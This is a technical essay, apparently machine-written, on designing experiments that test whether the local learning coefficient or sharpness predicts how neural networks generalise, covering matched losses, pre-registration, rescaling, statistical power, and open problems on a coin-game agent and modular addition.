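The networks being compared must have very nearly equal training losses. In Watanabe's free energy formula, with 100,000 examples, lowering the LLC by 1 has the same effect as lowering the loss by only 0.000115, so two networks whose losses agree to three decimal places may not match closely enough. The experimenter should stop training each network at the same loss, measured on the whole training set.

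If the test concerns question (b), the error on fresh data from the training source must match too. Li and colleagues checked their parentheses networks on 1,000 held-out strings. "Almost nested" strings make up about 0.25% of that source, so a network that mislabelled all of them would make only two or three mistakes in that sample. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 250 such strings.

For question (a), the training losses must match, but the errors on fresh data must be allowed to differ, because the criteria are supposed to predict those errors.

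### Choosing the measure in advance

The settings of the LLC estimator can reverse the ranking of the valley and the bowl, and Andriushchenko and colleagues tried 12 definitions of sharpness. If 12 useless measures each have an independent 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. The experimenter should therefore write down the measure, its settings and the direction of its prediction before looking at the results.

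One can choose the estimator's settings by testing it on models with known coefficients. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that calculates the exact coefficient at a point for any polynomial loss in two parameters. At most points where the loss is zero, the coefficient is simply 1/k, where k is the power of the factor that is zero there. The loss u²v⁴, for example, has a coefficient of 1/2 where only u is zero and 1/4 where only v is zero. An estimator that fails on such cases is unlikely to work on a network, but passing them is weak evidence that it will. Earlier researchers estimated the coefficients of parts of transformers by sampling, and had no exact values to compare them with.

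### Checking which rule a network uses

A success rate may not show what an agent has learned to look for. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a game-playing agent that trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. On test levels it collected the coin 59.13% of the time, but an agent that did nothing except run and jump to the right at random scored only 3.63 percentage points lower, because the coin was often in its way. The trained agent may have gained those points just by avoiding monsters and lava.

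As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that completely ignored the coin would still pick it up. Their agents picked it up more often than that, even when the coin had never moved during training. This suggests that the agents did not follow a pure "move right" rule.

A better check uses pairs of situations that are identical except for the position of the coin, and records what the agent does wherever the two rules require different actions. The experimenter should also allow for networks that follow neither rule, like the 18 parentheses networks that looked only at the first symbol.

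### Rescaling the parameters

Next, the experimenter rescales each network's layers in ways that leave its function unchanged, and repeats the measurement. If the ranking of the two solutions changes, the measure fails the test.

In the model a·b·x1 + c·x2, for example, the trace of the Hessian is 4 at (a, b, c) = (0.707, 0.707, 0.5) and 6 at (1, 1, 0), so the first solution is flatter by this measure. Multiplying the first solution's a by ten and dividing its b by ten raises its trace to 102 without changing any prediction, which reverses the ranking. Vardhan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the lowest trace that each solution can reach by rescaling.

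The exact LLC passes this test at interior points of the parameter space, by a theorem that *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) cites. Estimates of the LLC can fail it, however. Passing the test also doesn't show that a measure predicts anything, because a measure that gave every network the same score would pass.

### Changing one property at a time

A property may correlate with generalisation because something else, such as the learning rate, affects both, so the experimenter must change the property directly. Changing the LLC usually changes other things too. For example, replacing a parameter w by w³ turns a loss of w² into w⁶, which lowers the LLC from 1/2 to 1/6, but also reduces the curvature at zero from 2 to 0 and slows gradient descent near zero.

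Changing the curvature without changing the LLC is easier, because a smooth change of units does this. Gradient descent can then reach a different solution, as the earlier linear example showed. A Bayesian sampler would be unaffected if the experimenter also converted the prior to the new units. Running gradient descent and the sampler on the same task would therefore separate the effect of the optimiser from that of posterior volume.

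Another approach is to change the training data. With the equations that Wang and Murfet used to reweight training strings, an experimenter can also keep a property constant by including it with a target change of zero.

Suppose that adding a little weight to each of three strings changes a solution's LLC at rates of 2, 1 and 0, and its curvature at rates of 1, 1 and 0. Changing the weights by −ε, ε and 0 then changes the LLC by −2ε + ε = −ε and the curvature by −ε + ε = 0. But if the rates for curvature were 4, 2 and 0, every reweighting would change the curvature by twice as much as the LLC, so none could change one without changing the other. The experimenter can check whether the rates are proportional before training any new networks.

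The calculation is reliable only for small changes in the data, so the experimenter should measure every property again after any intervention, including those meant to stay fixed. Reweighting the data can also make one rule easier to learn for reasons unrelated to the LLC, so a second intervention should change how hard the rules are to learn without changing their LLCs.

### Counting the other rule as correct

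A criterion can predict which rule a network learns without predicting which rule is right. To test these two predictions separately, the experimenter scores the same networks twice on the outside test, counting a different rule as correct each time. The networks don't need retraining, because the two rules agree on all the training data.

Suppose a criterion favours Nested over Equal-Count in the parentheses task, and most networks do learn Nested. The criterion has predicted what the networks learned, whichever rule is correct. But it identifies the correct rule only if that rule is Nested, as the two-worlds argument implies.

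To show that a criterion tends to find the right answer in practice, researchers would have to test it on many real changes of source. They would need about 194 independent cases to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a criterion that is right 60% of the time from a coin flip, at a 5% significance level. Many networks tested on the same change of source count as only one case.

### How many runs

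In Wang and Murfet's experiment with "almost equal" strings, the average share of test strings that the networks rejected rose from 31% to 50%. Suppose a new experiment is meant to detect a rise of that size in the share of runs that learn Nested. The usual aims are an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is about

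n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / (p2 − p1)²

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the chance of detection. With p1 = 0.31 and p2 = 0.50, this gives 7.85 × 0.464/0.0361, or about 100 runs per condition. A rise from 31% to 41% would take about 360.

Li's group trained 15 networks for each combination of settings, using five seeds and three data orders. Even if the 15 were independent, a test on them would detect the change from 31% to 50% only about 19% of the time.

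Wang and Murfet did train 100 networks per condition, but from only ten seeds combined with ten data orders. Runs that share a seed may behave alike, and so may runs that share a data order. Suppose that seeds account for 10% of the variation between runs and data orders for another 10%. The variance of the average is then the variance of a single run multiplied by

0.1/10 + 0.1/10 + 0.8/100 = 0.028

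This equals the variance from about 36 independent runs, and with 36 runs per condition the chance of detecting the change falls below 40%. Using the same seeds in both conditions can recover some of the lost statistical power, because any effect that a seed has in both conditions cancels in the difference between the averages. But giving every run its own seed and data order is simpler and requires no more computing.

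### The coin problem

Levine poses two problems whose exact solutions would test the criteria without sampling error. Neither seems to have had a published solution by early October 2026.

One test is a one-dimensional version of the coin game of Langosco and colleagues. A two-layer network learns by gradient descent on the logistic loss to imitate an agent that always goes to the coin. The coin is usually at the right-hand end, but in a fraction ε of training episodes its position is random. The problem is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network moves right when the coin is to the left of the agent. The answer may depend on ε, the width of the network and how the input encodes the state.

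The encoding, rather than the starting weights, decides what linear policies learn. For example, suppose the input is (1, k) when the coin is on the right and (1, −k) when it is on the left, and a positive score means "move right". If ε is zero, every training input is (1, k), and training turns the weights towards that direction. When the coin is on the left, the score is then proportional to 1 − k². The encodings with k = 0.5 and k = 2 contain the same information, but they lead to different behaviour. With k = 0.5 the score is positive, so the agent moves right and misses the coin. With k = 2 it is negative, so the agent goes to the coin.

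Now let the coin be on the left in 1% of the training states, with k = 0.5. The only linear policies that fit every state go to the coin, so training for long enough produces a policy that does this. But gradient descent from zero, with a learning rate of 1, first learns to move right, and it takes 500 to 600 steps to learn to go left when the coin is there. If the coin is on the left in only 0.1% of the states, this takes more than ten times as long.

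With two ReLU units, the starting weights can matter even if training never ends. For example, when k = 2 and ε = 0, a unit that responds to the training input and has a positive output weight turns towards (1, 2), so it eventually stops responding when the coin is on the left. If the other unit starts out responding only when the coin is on the left, it never receives a gradient. Its random starting weights alone then determine what the agent does there, and the agent is equally likely to go either way. With normally distributed starting weights, a given unit has about a 35% chance of starting like this. This example has only one training input, whereas Levine's problem has many positions.

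A solution would give an exact probability to compare with each criterion's prediction. The logistic loss has no minimum when a network fits every example, so anyone calculating curvature or an LLC here would have to stop training at a fixed loss or add weight decay.

Experiments on the full game suggest that the probability falls as ε rises. Langosco and colleagues found that when the coin had moved more often in training, agents were less likely to miss it and go to the end of the level. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied how far the coin could move instead. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. A theory that depended only on how often the coin moves would not account for this effect of distance.

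*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related theorem for a two-layer network trained on the logistic loss. The intended rule combines two inputs that are each uninformative alone, and a simpler shortcut feature is also available. The theorem concerns which of these SGD learns first, so it doesn't give the probability that Levine asks for.

### The Fourier problem

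Levine's other problem is whether a low LLC forces a network to use a method that people can read from its weights. The task is addition modulo an odd number p, and the loss is the squared error averaged over all p² pairs of numbers. The network is the one Cullen and colleagues analysed, with at least 2p − 1 hidden units. Each hidden unit's input weights form one table of p values for the first number, a, and another for the second, b. The unit adds its entries for a and b and squares the sum.

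Some exact fits use waves, in the following way:

1. Choose a frequency k. Let a unit's tables be cos(2πka/p + φ) and cos(2πkb/p + ψ). Squaring their sum produces several terms, including cos(2πk(a + b)/p + φ + ψ).
2. Let the output weight for answer c be cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ). With suitable phases φ and ψ, adding several such units cancels the unwanted terms and leaves a multiple of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
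3. Add these waves over all frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2. For p = 5, the sum is 2 at the correct answer and −0.5 at every other.
4. Add 0.5 and divide by 2.5, which gives 1 at the correct answer and 0 elsewhere.

In such a fit, each contributing unit uses a single frequency, and each table may also include a constant. Levine asks whether every exact fit with the lowest LLC has this form, within a fixed ball of parameter space that contains at least one such fit. The smallest interesting case is p = 5 with nine units.

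That case has 135 parameters and must produce 125 correct numbers. Besides the rescaling that Cullen and colleagues count, adding a constant to one of a unit's tables and subtracting it from the other leaves every output unchanged. Each unit therefore has two free directions, which gives at least 18 where all nine units contribute, so the LLC is at most (135 − 18)/2 = 58.5. Their formula, which also covers inputs outside the task, gives 63. It is not known which fits have the lowest LLC. Because the loss is an average of squares, the LLC is half of an algebraic quantity called the real log canonical threshold, calculated from the 125 separate errors. Computer algebra could in principle find it, but the exact algorithm described above handles only two parameters.

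*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports a corresponding theorem about implicit bias, proved by Morwani and colleagues. If a network of this type has at least 4(p − 1) units and the widest possible margin, then every unit uses a single frequency and the network as a whole uses all of them. For p = 5 this requires at least 16 units, so the theorem does not cover the nine-unit case. If the fit with the lowest LLC in a network of 16 or more units lacked this form, it would differ from the widest-margin solution to the same task. Experimenters could then check which of the two training reaches, but they would need to compare them carefully because Levine's problem uses squared error and margins apply to classification losses.

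A neighbouring problem in the same collection, now solved, is whether training a single ReLU unit on modular addition, with the usual classification loss and no weight decay, always leads to a single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that it does not. In the counterexample, the unit starts out responding only to the pair (0, 0), and its output weights give the correct answer a lower score than the others. Gradient descent reduces the loss partly by weakening the response, which reaches zero while the output weights are still wrong. The unit then receives no gradient, so its weights stop changing. The variation in these weights is spread equally over all the frequencies, with half in each for p = 5 and about 4% in each for p = 53. Similar starting weights give the same result, so it occurs with positive probability.

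Memana's result is about where training goes, while Levine's problem is about which exact fits have the lowest LLC. A single unit cannot learn the whole addition table, so the final state in the counterexample isn't an exact fit. The proof also depends on ReLU units giving exactly zero for negative inputs, and the question remains open for units whose output is always positive.
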